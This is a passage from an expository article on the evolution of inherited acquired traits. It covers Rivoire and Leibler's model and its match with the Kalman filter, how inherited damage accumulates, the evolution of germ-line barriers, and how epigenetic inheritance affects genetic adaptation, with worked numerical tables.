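|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The best mutation variance is close to 0.5. At that level, perfectly adapted individuals must leave about two offspring each to keep the population from shrinking, compared with about 14 without mutation.

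Rivoire and Leibler also asked whether new variation should enter the genotype, where offspring inherit it, or only the phenotype. The answer depends on *a* and on how much the optimum varies over time. If the overall variance of the optimum is 4*S*², the best population has only non-inherited variation when *a* is below 1/3, both kinds when *a* is between 1/3 and 0.6, and only inherited variation when *a* is above 0.6. If the variance is ½*S*², any variation is harmful until *a* exceeds 0.6, and then only inherited variation helps. When successive generations face unrelated conditions, offspring gain nothing from inheriting a parent's beneficial deviation, but if they vary, a few may still fit the new conditions.

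### The match with the Kalman filter

An aircraft's guidance system estimates the aircraft's position from two imperfect sources: a prediction based on where it was a moment ago and a new instrument reading. The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s, weights them by their reliability. If the prediction has error variance *P* and the reading has error variance *R*, the reading gets the weight *P*/(*P* + *R*) and the prediction gets the rest.

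Offspring face the same problem when they have an inherited state and a cue. Rivoire and Leibler found that the best weights match the filter's exactly in a limiting case. The phenotype must equal the genotype, and selection must be so strict that only individuals exactly at the optimum reproduce (*S* = 0). Every parent's genotype is then a perfect record of the conditions it lived in. Multiplying it by *a* gives the best prediction of the next optimum, and the error variance of that prediction is *V*, the variance of the disturbance *b*ₜ. The best weights are

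κ = *V*/(*V* + *R*) for the cue, and *h* = *a*(1 − κ) for the inherited state.

Suppose *a* = 0.9, *V* = 1, the parent's genotype is 10 and the cue is 13. The prediction is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the cue has error variance 1, it is as reliable as the prediction, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 0.45 × 10 + 0.5 × 13 = 11. If its error variance is 9, the best estimate is 0.81 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 9.4. The weights add to less than 1 because the optimum tends to return toward its long-run average, which is zero. Without a cue, the best weight on the inherited state is *a*.

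Rivoire (2015), in *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics*, gives formulas for how much growth each source of information adds. In the example they yield the following:

| Error variance of cue | Weight on cue | Weight on inherited state | Growth factor gained by adding the cue to inheritance | Growth factor gained by adding inheritance to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | × 1.41 | × 1.30 |
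| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | × 1.05 | × 1.92 |

Inherited information and a new cue are each worth less when the other is available, because they partly carry the same information. Inheritance multiplies the growth factor by about 2.3 without any cue, but by about 1.15 at *a* = 0.5. Rivoire and Leibler's earlier paper, *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010), showed that the gain without a cue depends only on how much one generation's conditions reveal about the next.

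The formula for the weights works only if the cue concerns the conditions that the offspring will meet. Rivoire and Leibler define the cue as a reading of the parent's own conditions, *x*ₜ. In the limiting case, the parent's genotype already records those conditions perfectly, so a noisy reading would add nothing and should get a weight of zero. Rivoire's later version corrects the timing, so that individuals combine the inherited state with a cue about the conditions they are about to face. The weight of 0.5 therefore applies to a chick that smells the berries around it, or to a parent that can sense the coming season, but not to a lesson the parent learned about its own surroundings.

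### When inherited information is imperfect

Such lessons become useful when selection is less strict, because the inherited state is then an unreliable record. *Speeding up backpropagation of gradients through the Kalman filter via closed-form expressions* (2023) gives the standard equations for an ordinary Kalman filter, in which uncertainty in the previous estimate carries over into the next prediction and raises the weight on the new reading. If a lineage had only noisy readings, without selection, the weight on the cue in the example would settle at 0.60 instead of 0.5 for an error variance of 1, and at 0.23 instead of 0.1 for an error variance of 9.

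McNamara, Dall and colleagues explain in *Detection vs Selection* that a parent's phenotype can be a running summary of the readings its ancestors received, so no one has to remember each reading separately. When the readings have an error variance of 1, the best estimate gives weights of about 0.60 to an individual's own reading, 0.22 to its parent's and 0.08 to its grandparent's. With an error variance of 9, the weights are 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11, so less accurate readings make it worthwhile to draw on more generations.

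Selection can also act as a filter without any sensing. Each generation, it closes a fraction σ²/(σ² + *S*²) of the gap to the optimum. This fraction has the same form as the Kalman weight, with the population's variance in place of the prediction's uncertainty and the width of the bell curve in place of the reading's error. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) derives the same correspondence in continuous time, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats selection and filtering within one general framework. Unlike a filter's uncertainty, which is only a number in a calculation, a population's variance reduces growth because it means some individuals are poorly adapted.

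Unlike an aircraft, a population also has members that can make different mistakes. Rivoire compares a cue that misleads everyone equally with sensors that err independently in each individual. Suppose that nothing is inherited, only exact matches survive, and the error variance equals the variance of the conditions. The information then multiplies the growth factor by 1.41 if the error is shared and by 2.2 if the errors are independent. With independent errors, there are nearly always some individuals close to the optimum, so the population avoids the collapses that most reduce long-term growth.

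Individuals should therefore give their own readings more weight than accuracy alone would justify. In this example the best weight is 0.62, although 0.5 would give the most accurate estimate. McNamara and colleagues prove that, under less strict selection, the best weight always lies between the most accurate weight and 1. They also find that the spread of individual readings removes the need for any extra random variation.

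### Storing a cue in the phenotype or the genotype

Rivoire and Leibler then compared two populations that receive the same cue about an individual's current conditions. In one, the cue affects only the individual's phenotype, which helps the individual but not its offspring. In the other, the cue affects only the genotype passed to offspring, which helps only the offspring. They optimised the remaining coefficients for each population and repeated the comparison for eight combinations of low and high mutation, developmental noise and cue error. In every combination, the population that used the cue in the transmitted genotype grew faster when autocorrelation was high, and the population that used it only in the phenotype grew faster when autocorrelation was low.

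It may seem odd that writing to the genotype ever wins, since offspring would surely prefer a fresh reading to an old one. The advantage is that a genotype can accumulate readings over many generations. A rough calculation that leaves out selection, mutation and developmental noise illustrates this. It again uses *a* = 0.9 and *V* = 1, and gives the error variance of the best estimate an individual can form:

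| Error variance of each reading | Own reading only | Ancestors' readings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3.32 | 2.67 | 2.06 |

A fresh reading is more accurate than the accumulated record if single readings are good, but if they are poor, the record is more accurate even though it is always at least a generation out of date. With the overall variance of the optimum held fixed, the two are equally accurate at an autocorrelation of about 0.96 for the good readings and 0.83 for the poor ones.

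The last column suggests that using both is best, but Rivoire and Leibler's comparison does not allow this. McNamara and colleagues extended the model so that offspring could combine up to four sources of information: their own reading while young, a reading their mother made as an adult, their mother's phenotype, and genes that selection has shaped. Each source has its own channel, whereas in Rivoire and Leibler's model the parent merges everything into one number.

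Only the offspring's own reading of the environment was of much use when autocorrelation was low. When autocorrelation was high, the best pair of sources was usually that reading and the mother's phenotype. Her phenotype was then informative both because it contained her ancestors' readings and because she had survived with it. Her separate adult reading added little, and the genes added almost nothing unless autocorrelation was very close to 1 or the phenotype was transmitted with large errors. If no environmental readings were available, the genes and the mother's phenotype were nearly interchangeable.

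McNamara and colleagues describe combining a reading of the environment with an inherited phenotype as a form of Lamarckism and a very efficient way to integrate information. However, they doubt that organisms can transmit phenotypes accurately enough for this to work, except through culture.

The strength of selection also affects these results. In *When to rely on maternal effects and when on phenotypic plasticity?*, Kuijper and Hoyle (2015) let the influence of the mother's phenotype evolve in an environment that fluctuated in a regular wave. Without plasticity, a substantial influence evolved only under strong selection. Under weak selection, mothers with very different phenotypes survived, so their phenotypes were a poor guide to the optimum. Plasticity made mothers' phenotypes more informative by bringing them closer to the optimum. By contrast, McNamara and colleagues cite a model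 by Uller and colleagues in which weak selection favours inheriting the mother's phenotype through epigenetic marks.

### Approaching an optimum and staying at it

Rivoire and Leibler tested the route from phenotype to genotype separately, without cues. They fixed the amount of developmental noise and optimized the weights on the inherited genotype and on the phenotype. The best weight on the phenotype was zero in two extreme cases, when conditions were uncorrelated between generations and when they were constant.

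The result for uncorrelated conditions is easy to explain because information from the parent is useless, so the best weight on the inherited genotype is also zero. The result for constant conditions seems to contradict the models in which Lamarckian inheritance does best in stable environments.

This is partly because the phenotype in this test contains no learning and differs from the genotype only by random accidents of development. Inheriting these accidents can still help when the optimum has moved, because individuals nearer the optimum have more offspring. Suppose individuals with genotype 0 develop phenotypes with mean 0 and variance 1, *S* is 1, and the optimum is at 2. The average parental phenotype, weighted by number of offspring, is then 1. Offspring that inherit their parent's phenotype start halfway to the optimum, while offspring that inherit only its genotype start at 0.

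If the optimum stays at 0, the average parent already has the right phenotype, and inheriting parents' random deviations from it only spreads the population out. With the same noise and selection, a population that inherits phenotypes outright has a growth factor about 13 percent lower than one that inherits genotypes. Rivoire and Leibler suggest that a separation between body and germ line, called a Weismann barrier, is beneficial only for traits under constant selection, such as basic cell functions. That is one possible reason for the barrier, and preventing the inheritance of damage is another.

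It matters more whether a population is already at its optimum or still approaching it. Λ is an average over unlimited time, so an advantage that lasts for a limited number of generations does not affect it. In the earlier example, the gap is ten units, the population spread is 1 and the bell curve has a width of 7. Because of its lag, a population without inherited learning accumulates about 23 fewer units of logarithmic growth over the whole approach than a rival with it, and ends up several billion times smaller. Averaged over a million generations, however, that difference is only 0.00002 per generation.

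Once the population has adapted, the learned gain *p* − *x* is zero, so there is nothing useful left to transmit. Any transmitted errors still reduce growth in every generation. A 1 percent reduction would cancel the whole advantage of adapting faster in about 2,300 generations. Lamarckian inheritance can therefore be very valuable soon after a change and slightly harmful long afterwards, even if the environment has not changed again.

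Kuijper and Hoyle simulated a well-adapted population whose optimum jumped once to a distant value and stayed there. Offspring soon evolved to copy part of their mother's phenotype, because the surviving mothers were those closest to the new optimum. Populations that could do this recovered tens of generations sooner than those that could adapt only genetically, and those that also had plasticity recovered fastest. The copying lasted several hundred generations. It was then replaced by a slight opposite effect, in which mothers with unusually high values made their offspring's values a little lower. This effect reduces variation, which is all that still lowers fitness once the population's mean matches the optimum.

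The last step still lacks experimental evidence. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* reports on populations that lived at a constant 20 or 25 °C for 30 generations. None evolved the predicted negative effect, and mothers still had a positive effect on their offspring's total reproduction. But 30 generations may be too few, since the positive phase lasted much longer than that in Kuijper and Hoyle's simulations.

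A lineage would do best if it could change its weights when conditions change. Rivoire and Leibler's coefficients stay fixed, but engineers also use adaptive filters, which adjust the weight on new readings when these don't match predictions. *The self-tuned sensitivity of circadian clocks* (2019) interprets the daily clocks of organisms and the stress response of yeast as filters of this kind. In its model, adjustable weights outperformed fixed ones only if conditions varied enough, with stressful periods that were both long and severe.

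### Costs the model omits

Rivoire and Leibler's model assumes that an organism needs no energy or machinery to sense its surroundings, write a cue into its genotype, copy its genotype accurately or suppress variation. In real organisms, suppressing variation through error correction can take a lot of both. The model also finds the best scheme for one trait at a time, but an organism could not maintain a separate system of inheritance for every trait.

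Rivoire and Leibler accept that their comparison between selection and Lamarckian inheritance is not a fair one. Selection needs no special mechanism, because poorly adapted individuals leave fewer offspring. Writing acquired information into the genotype requires machinery, and that machinery must be inherited reliably to be of any use, so a reliable Darwinian system has to come first.

Later models include some of these disadvantages. Kuijper and Hoyle made both plasticity and reliance on the mother's phenotype reduce survival, and the temporary phase of copying after a sudden change still evolved when the reduction was large. *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) models organisms that lose some fitness by maintaining a defence even when no pathogen is present, more when they use it, and most when they are infected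 without protection. Acquired immunity that offspring inherit, as in CRISPR, was the best strategy for some patterns of infection. For others, the best strategy was a fixed inborn defence, immunity that individuals acquire but do not pass on, or a population in which only some individuals have protection.

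## Inherited damage and the case for a barrier

Most of the models so far assume that parents pass on only what they learned, but parents also accumulate injuries, wear and errors over a lifetime. In *The Inheritance of Phenotypes*, Lachmann and Jablonka argue that much of what a parent acquires may harm offspring that inherit it, because it comes from "factors such as accidents, injuries, and aging".

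The objection goes back at least to 1890, when William Platt Ball argued in *Are the Effects of Use and Disuse Inherited?* that each individual does better with a fresh start. If offspring inherited the effects of exercise, they would also inherit the effects of hardship, disease and accident. Ball thought even useful changes would become harmful if they accumulated over generations. The heart would grow too large because it never rests, and organs that an animal needs but seldom uses would shrink. If the back teeth lengthened with use, the front teeth could no longer meet.

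Richard Dawkins put the case more bluntly in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He wrote of acquired characters that "the vast majority of them are injuries", so a lineage that inherited them indiscriminately would become more decrepit with every generation. He conceded that a mechanism might in theory pass on only the improvements, but he asked why any acquired characters are improvements at all. Friction ought to wear skin away, as it does the parts of a machine. Skin thickens instead because ancestors whose skin responded that way left more offspring. Animals likewise learn to avoid what harms them because selection has made harmful things painful. On this view, inherited learning can help only where ordinary selection has already made learning useful.

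How much inherited damage a lineage can tolerate depends on how fast damage arises and how much of it disappears between generations. Counting injuries isn't enough to work this out, since one valuable skill may outweigh many small injuries.

### How inherited damage builds up

A simple recursion illustrates this. Let *H* be the damage an individual inherits and *d* the new damage it suffers during its life. Its offspring inherit

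*H*′ = (1 − *r*)(*H* + *q d*),

where *q* is the transmission share and *r* the reset share. If *r* is above zero, inherited damage levels off at *q d*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With full transmission (*q* = 1), this gives:

| Reset share *r* | Final level of inherited damage | Generations to reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 × the new damage per generation | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 × | about 7 |
| 0.01 | 99 × | about 69 |
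| 0 | no limit | – |

Changing the reset share, *r*, affects the final level of damage much more when *r* is small. Raising *r* from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers that level by about 91 percent. If nothing erases damage, as when someone copies an AI model's weights exactly, cutting the transmission share even to a tiny value slows the build-up but doesn't stop it.

Gains from learning, by contrast, shrink as a lineage nears its optimum. Suppose the earlier lineage, whose 10-unit gap closes by 20 percent per generation, also accumulates 0.1 units of permanent damage per generation, with each unit of damage as harmful as a unit of distance from the optimum.

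| Generation | Gain it adds | Damage it adds | Total gain minus total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7.93 |
| 14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 8.16 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 8.15 |
| 30 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 6.99 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

From the fifteenth generation on, passing on new changes does more harm than good. A lineage that stopped doing so after the fourteenth generation, but kept what it had already inherited, would stay at 8.16, while one that continued would lose its whole advantage by the hundredth.

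This result holds only if learning cannot repair the damage. If learning could correct it like any other distance from the optimum, the lineage would settle only half a unit away, where each generation repairs as much damage as it adds. The damage argument therefore applies more to scars and worn organs than to bad habits, which an individual may be able to unlearn.

Erasing more between generations also has a price if the same process erases gains and damage alike. In the same example, newborns end up with the following:

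| Reset share *r* | Inherited gain | Inherited damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.05 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best reset share is about 0.05. Complete erasure removes all the damage but also all the gains, and almost no erasure is even worse. A process that erased only the damage would leave newborns with the full 10 units, but it would have to distinguish damage from gains. Ball noted that this can be hard even within one organ. Use wears a claw down but also makes it grow faster, and he asked which effect the offspring would inherit.

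### How selection removes damage

Selection can remove some inherited damage without any mechanism for recognising it. Suppose injuries strike at random, with an average of 0.1 new ones per individual in each generation. Offspring inherit all of their parent's injuries, and each injury reduces an individual's number of offspring by 10 percent. In a large population, selection then lowers the average number of injuries by 10 percent per generation, as a reset share of 0.1 would. Eventually, the average newborn has 0.9 inherited injuries, and about 41 percent of newborns have none.

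At that point, this kind of erasure leaves the population with about 10 percent fewer young than it would produce without injuries. Milder injuries don't reduce this loss in the long run, because selection removes them more slowly. If each injury reduces the number of offspring by only 1 percent, the average newborn inherits 9.9 of them, and the population still produces about 10 percent fewer young.

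Mild injuries also make the population more vulnerable to chance. When newborns inherit an average of 9.9 injuries, only about one in 20,000 inherits none. In an asexual population of 10,000, the uninjured line soon dies out by chance, permanently. The least injured remaining line is then at the same risk. Geneticists call this Muller's ratchet when the damage consists of harmful mutations. Interbreeding can reverse it by combining the undamaged parts of two parents.

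Selection cannot remove wear that affects everyone equally. If every individual loses the same amount of function in each generation, parents don't differ in wear, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the whole loss appears in the transmission term. Selection also cannot remove harm that appears only after an individual has finished reproducing. And it may preserve damage that comes with a benefit. The bird that tried the most berries may have the best preferences and the most damaged liver, and if its chicks inherit both, selection for the preferences also spreads the liver damage.

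Many animals select among germ cells, which wastes fewer resources than selecting among offspring because each failure loses a cell instead of a young animal. According to *Mechanisms of germ cell survival and plasticity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm *C. elegans* destroys some of its developing germ cells, which keeps damaged DNA from reaching the next generation. *Epigenetic resetting in the human germ line entails histone modification remodeling* (2023) describes similar selection in mammals, where many germ cells die before birth.

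The same paper suggests that erasing chemical marks may help this filter work. Some of the marks silence stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome. When an early germ cell loses many of its marks, the loss may expose any such stretch that is abnormally active, and the cell may then die. In mice, germ cells finish losing their DNA marks during a period when many of the cells die. This timing fits the idea but could have other causes.

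### Sharing damage between daughter cells

When a bacterium divides in two, it leaves no body behind, so its daughters inherit any damage it cannot repair. They can inherit unequal shares, and a small model shows why that matters.

Suppose each cell acquires one unit of damage between its birth and its division. If it divides the damage equally, each daughter gets half, which is the recursion with *r* = 0.5. Over generations, the damage settles at one unit at birth and two at division. If division is completely unequal, one daughter inherits all the damage and the other inherits none. The undamaged daughter's line can continue indefinitely, while the damaged daughter gains another unit with every division until it dies.

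Which way of dividing is better depends on how much damage a cell can tolerate. Starting from a clean cell:

| A cell dies before dividing if its damage exceeds | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | all die in the third generation | the number of dividing cells stays constant |
| 2.5 units | population doubles each generation | population grows 1.62-fold each generation |

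Equal shares of damage are better if they keep every cell below the dangerous level, but unequal shares are better if equal ones would put every cell above it. Unequal shares can also be better when survival falls gradually as damage increases. For example, if 90 percent of cells with one unit of damage survive to divide, 60 percent of those with two and none of those with three, the population grows 1.31-fold per generation with unequal shares and 1.20-fold with equal ones.

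Passing more damage to one daughter cell than to the other solves the problem of uniform wear. Damage still occurs equally in every cell, but selection can act on the difference between the daughters. One line stays clean enough to continue while the other ages and dies, much like germ cells and the body. Damage alone can therefore favour something like a germ line in a single-celled organism, without any process that distinguishes damage from useful changes. But if the daughter that received more damage also kept the useful changes, the clean line would lose them.

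### Can passing on harmful changes help?

Osmanović, Rabin and Soen (2025), in *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges*, reached a surprising result about harmful changes. In their model, each individual has a state *x*, which can stand for gene activity, gut bacteria or anything else that changes during life and passes to offspring. The birth rate *B* is the same for everyone. With *N* individuals and an optimum at *x*₀, the death rate is

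*cN* + *b*(*x* − *x*₀)²,

so individuals die faster in a crowded population and when they are far from the optimum.

During an individual's life, its state drifts at random with strength *D* and responds to the environment with strength *v*. The response moves the individual toward the optimum if *v* is negative and away from it if *v* is positive, as might happen with a reaction that evolved for other circumstances. In the basic version, offspring inherit the parent's current state exactly (*q* = 1 and *r* = 0).

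When the optimum stays fixed, the states settle into a bell curve around it with variance

*V* = *v* + √(*v*² + *D*/*b*),

and the population settles at (*B* − *bV*)/*c* individuals. Helpful responses narrow the curve and so enlarge the population. Harmful ones widen it and make the population smaller.

Osmanović and colleagues then moved the optimum in two patterns. When the optimum jumped back and forth between two values, more helpful responses and less random change always left a larger population after recovery. When it kept jumping in the same direction, helpful responses were again best, but a weak harmful response could be better than none in populations with little random change. The harmful response pushes individuals away from the optimum on both sides, so some end up on the side to which the optimum moves next and survive. For the same reason, a weak harmful response could also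 speed up recovery from a single jump, but stronger ones slowed or prevented recovery.

The researchers measured each population relative to its own size in a constant environment. A harmful response reduces that size too, so the comparison may flatter it. The model's equations make it possible to check the absolute numbers if the optimum moves steadily instead of in jumps. With a speed of *g* per unit of time, the population's mean lags behind by

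*g*/(2*b*√(*v*² + *D*/*b*)).

The table uses *B* = *b* = *c* = 1, so time is measured in generations and the largest possible population is 1. *D* is 0.0001 for little random change and 0.0101 for more. The responses have *v* = 0.1 and *v* = −0.1.

| Changes during life | Population size, fixed optimum | Population size, optimum moving 0.05 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Little random change, no response | 0.99 | dies out |
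| Little random change, harmful response | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| More random change, no response | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Little random change, helpful response | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The finding therefore holds in absolute numbers too, since a harmful response can save a population that would otherwise die out. But it is a worse way to survive than a helpful response or extra random change. The lag depends on *v*², so a helpful response of the same strength reduces it just as much and also keeps individuals closer together. Extra random change reduces the lag equally with less harm. The three surviving populations look almost the same on the researchers' relative measure, at 92, 93 and 94 percent of their size in a constant environment.

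The equations also treat the population as a smooth curve that never reaches zero, so a tiny fraction of an individual far from the mean can found the next population. A small real population may have no individuals that far from the mean.

The result doesn't weaken the objection of Ball and Dawkins. In the model, a harmful change is a move to a state that may later become the best one, whereas no later environment is likely to favour a scarred liver or a broken leg. Inheritance can also add variation without being useful, as *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance increases trait variation but is not adaptive* reports.

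Osmanović and colleagues fitted the model to three experiments with microbes, but none of the fits used a harmful response. In the first experiment, soil bacteria lived on a toxic food source while researchers diluted them 100-fold every day. Their numbers fell for about five days, as expected, but then recovered. The model reproduced this with a weak helpful response. In the second, yeast could no longer make an essential nutrient after a change of sugar, and recovered within 10 to 20 generations. The model fitted this best with random change alone. In the third, yeast strains with different rates of gene silencing adapted to a drug, which the model reproduced with different strengths of helpful response.

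The model also leaves open whether inheritance itself was an advantage. The researchers varied the response and the accuracy of copying, but offspring always started from the parent's state, with or without random errors. They did not compare this with a population that responded the same way but reset its offspring to a common starting point. That comparison is needed to show when a barrier is better.

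### Why selection might build a barrier

A barrier can take several forms. An organism may restrict reproduction to certain cells, erase acquired marks in those cells, or prevent the rest of the body from influencing them. Explaining one of these doesn't automatically explain the others.

Germ cells and early embryos remove many of the chemical marks that affect gene activity, but some survive and may persist, fade or accumulate over generations. Uller, English and Pen (2015), in *When is incomplete epigenetic resetting in germ cells favoured by natural selection?*, modelled when this incomplete erasure is an advantage rather than mere imprecision. In their model, it helps when the environment changes rarely relative to the length of a generation and when cues from the mother and the surroundings are unreliable, because the surviving marks then prevent offspring from developing a phenotype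 that doesn't suit their conditions. Erasure should therefore be more thorough where conditions change often or where the young can judge them well for themselves.

In that model, erasure is useful because marks may be out of date. The damage recursion adds a reason to erase them even when conditions never change. The two reasons should reinforce each other, so the best reset share in an environment that both changes and causes damage is probably higher than either reason alone would suggest.

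Multicellular organisms have another reason to erase epigenetic marks. *Three epigenetic information channels and their different roles in evolution* points out that they use these marks to keep their cells specialised, so that a dividing skin cell produces more skin cells. Marks that keep cells specialised can interfere with marks that carry information between generations. An egg that inherited a skin cell's marks would have to lose them before it could build a whole body. Single-celled organisms don't have this conflict, so they can use epigenetic marks freely as a second system of inheritance.

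Lachmann and Libby (2016), in *Epigenetic inheritance systems contribute to the evolution of a germline*, showed that specialisation can also lead to a separate germ line, even without damage. The organism in their model has two types of cell, A and B. Both produce spores, and a spore of either type grows into an adult with the same numbers of A and B cells. An A cell acquires a useful epigenetic change and becomes A′. Organisms with A′ cells produce *f* times as many spores as the others. But the change disappears whenever an A′ cell turns into a B cell, and B cells can only produce ordinary A cells. Spores from B cells therefore start lineages without the benefit.

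If an adult has *N*_A cells of the first type and *N*_B of the second, the change spreads only if

*f* *N*_A > *N*_A + *N*_B.

The benefit has to make up for all the spores that lose it. *f* must be greater than 1.25 with four A cells and one B cell, and greater than 2 with equal numbers of each.

Once the change has spread, selection favours B cells that stop reproducing and pass their resources to A′ cells, even if much is lost in the transfer. With *f* = 1.3, four A′ cells and one B cell, an adult produces 5.2 spores with the benefit and 1.3 without it, counting an ordinary cell's output as 1. If the B cell stops reproducing and half its resources are lost, the adult produces 5.85 spores, 10 percent fewer in total. But all of these spores have the benefit, so the number with it rises by 12.5 percent. Lineages without the benefit eventually die out, so only that increase matters in the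 long run. In a simulation with these values and 1,000 organisms, the B cells had almost stopped reproducing by generation 1,000.

Earlier explanations usually assumed that a germ line immediately increases an organism's total number of offspring because specialised cells do their jobs better. In Lachmann and Libby's model, an organism with a germ line has fewer offspring at first. Other explanations relied on conflict between cells after a genetic mutation. But an offspring that inherits a mutation carries it in every cell, so each conflict lasts only one generation, although new mutations can start it again. The epigenetic difference in Lachmann and Libby's model reappears in every generation because development keeps producing B cells that have lost the change.

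The process has limits. If B cells acquired a way to produce A′ cells, selection would restore the B cells' ability to reproduce, and would do so faster the more resources the transfer wasted. In sexual organisms, the marks from different cell types have to work together when two gametes combine, which may force all gametes to have the same marks. If the marks become completely uniform, the process stops. The initial benefit also has to be large, since a change that increases the number of spores by 5 percent could spread only if B cells made up less than 5 percent of the adult.

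The explanations make different predictions about what a barrier should keep out and where it should be weak:

| Problem the barrier solves | What should evolve | Where the barrier should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring inherit injuries and wear | Erasure of marks, and a line of cells that stays clean | Where little damage arises or selection removes it cheaply |
| Inherited marks are out of date | More complete erasure | Where conditions last long and cues are unreliable |
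| Marks that specialise body cells are wrong for an egg | Erasure of those marks | In single-celled organisms |
| Body cells lose useful states | Reproduction by fewer types of cell | Where every cell type can restore those states |

Rivoire and Leibler's result adds the case of traits under constant selection, where inheriting random accidents of development only spreads a population out.

The germ line in Lachmann and Libby's model differs most from the barrier that Weismann had in mind. It keeps body cells from founding new organisms, but it evolves because the reproducing cells benefit the lineage by passing on a state that arose during life, so erasing that state completely would remove the benefit. The model can explain why only some cells reproduce, but not why mammals then erase most of the marks in those cells. Damage, outdated information and the marks of specialised cells can explain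 that erasure.

Comparing short-lived and long-lived organisms does little to distinguish these reasons. Lind and Spagopoulou report that offspring are expected to inherit environmentally induced states more often in organisms with short life cycles than in long-lived mammals. The model by Uller and colleagues predicts this pattern because conditions are more likely to outlast a short generation. The recursion also predicts it, because a short life leaves less time for damage.

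Plants may offer a better test, because many of them can reproduce from cells in several parts of the body. Lachmann and Libby suggest comparing the fitness of offspring that come from different cell types. If some offspring do worse because they inherited damage, the deficit should grow with the age of the tissue they came from. If they do worse because development erased a useful mark, the deficit should be about the same regardless of the tissue's age.

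## How inherited acquired changes alter genetic evolution

Many organisms inherit through two channels. DNA changes slowly and keeps its changes for a very long time, while epigenetic marks and learned behaviour change quickly and easily disappear. When conditions change, the fast channel usually responds first, which affects how natural selection acts on the genes. This early response can help genetic adaptation by keeping a population alive until useful mutations arise, or by creating conditions in which a mutation becomes useful. It can also hinder it, because individuals that already do well gain little from a mutation.

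### Following both channels

Day and Bonduriansky (2011), in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance*, extended the Price equation to follow both channels together. Let *g* be the value an individual inherits through its genes and *h* the value it inherits in any other way. If generations do not overlap and individuals differ only slightly, the population means change in one generation by

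Δ*ḡ* = *V*_g β_g + *C* β_h

Δ*h̄* = *V*_h β_h + *C* β_g + *T*.

*V*_g and *V*_h are the variances of *g* and *h*, and *C* is their covariance. The selection gradients β_g and β_h measure how much relative fitness rises with each value. *T* is the transmission term for *h*, which includes learning and erasure. The first equation has no such term because mutation is assumed to be unbiased.

The fast channel can affect the genes in two ways. First, if *C* is positive, a gene can spread because its carriers also tend to have a useful non-genetic state. Second, β_g can depend on *h̄*. For example, suppose fitness depends on the sum of *g* and *h*, and the population is five units from the optimum. Selection near an optimum is roughly proportional to the remaining distance, so an inherited non-genetic change that covers four of the five units cuts selection on the genes to about a fifth.

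In one of Day and Bonduriansky's examples, the genetic value halves even as the average trait rises to its optimum. Offspring develop a trait equal to their genetic value plus 0.9 times their mother's trait. The trait starts at 2, with genes and non-genetic inheritance supplying 1 each, and the optimum is 5. At equilibrium the average trait is 5, but the genes supply only 0.5 of it.

### Surviving until a mutation arrives

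Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population that is dying out adapts in time to recover. Rates measured in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* suggest why a fast source of heritable change could matter. Kronholm (2018) reports in *Role of epigenetic variation in adaptation* that a site on the plant's DNA gains a methyl group, a chemical mark that can help switch a gene off, with a probability of 0.000256 per generation and loses one with a probability of 0.00063. The probability of a genetic mutation at a given site is only 0.000000007.

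Suppose 10,000 plants face new conditions in which they leave 0.95 offspring each, but would leave 1.02 if one of their genes were silenced. About 190,000 more plants are born before the population dies out. If a single mark is enough to silence the gene, about 49 of these plants acquire it. Each has roughly a 4 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage, since most new lineages disappear by chance while they are rare. The population then has about an 85 percent chance of survival. If survival instead required a mutation at one particular site, the chance would be about 1 in 19,000. Mutations at many sites can disable a gene, but even with 1,000 such sites the chance would be only about 5 percent.

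Kronholm's marks arise from copying errors and are random with respect to fitness, so they are not acquired characters in Lamarck's sense. Environmentally induced changes could rescue a population even faster. Burggren (2016), in *Epigenetic Inheritance and Its Role in Evolutionary Biology*, points out that such a change can appear in many individuals at once, whereas a mutation starts in one.

*The implications of nongenetic inheritance for evolution in changing environments*, a 2012 review by Bonduriansky, Crean and Day, describes models by Pál and Miklós in which non-genetic inheritance is an advantage only while the population is far from the optimum. Kuijper and Hoyle's simulations show the same pattern. Near the optimum, selection favours genes that produce the same trait without help from the environment or the parents, because genes are more stable. Biologists call this replacement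 genetic assimilation.

The same review warns that these models assume the inherited changes are at least potentially useful. Rats exposed to certain hormone-disrupting chemicals had male descendants with low fertility for several generations. In the example above, inherited damage that lowered the average number of offspring from 0.95 to 0.90 would leave about 90,000 births before extinction, giving a rescuing mutation less than half as many chances to arise.

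### When a mutation has little left to add

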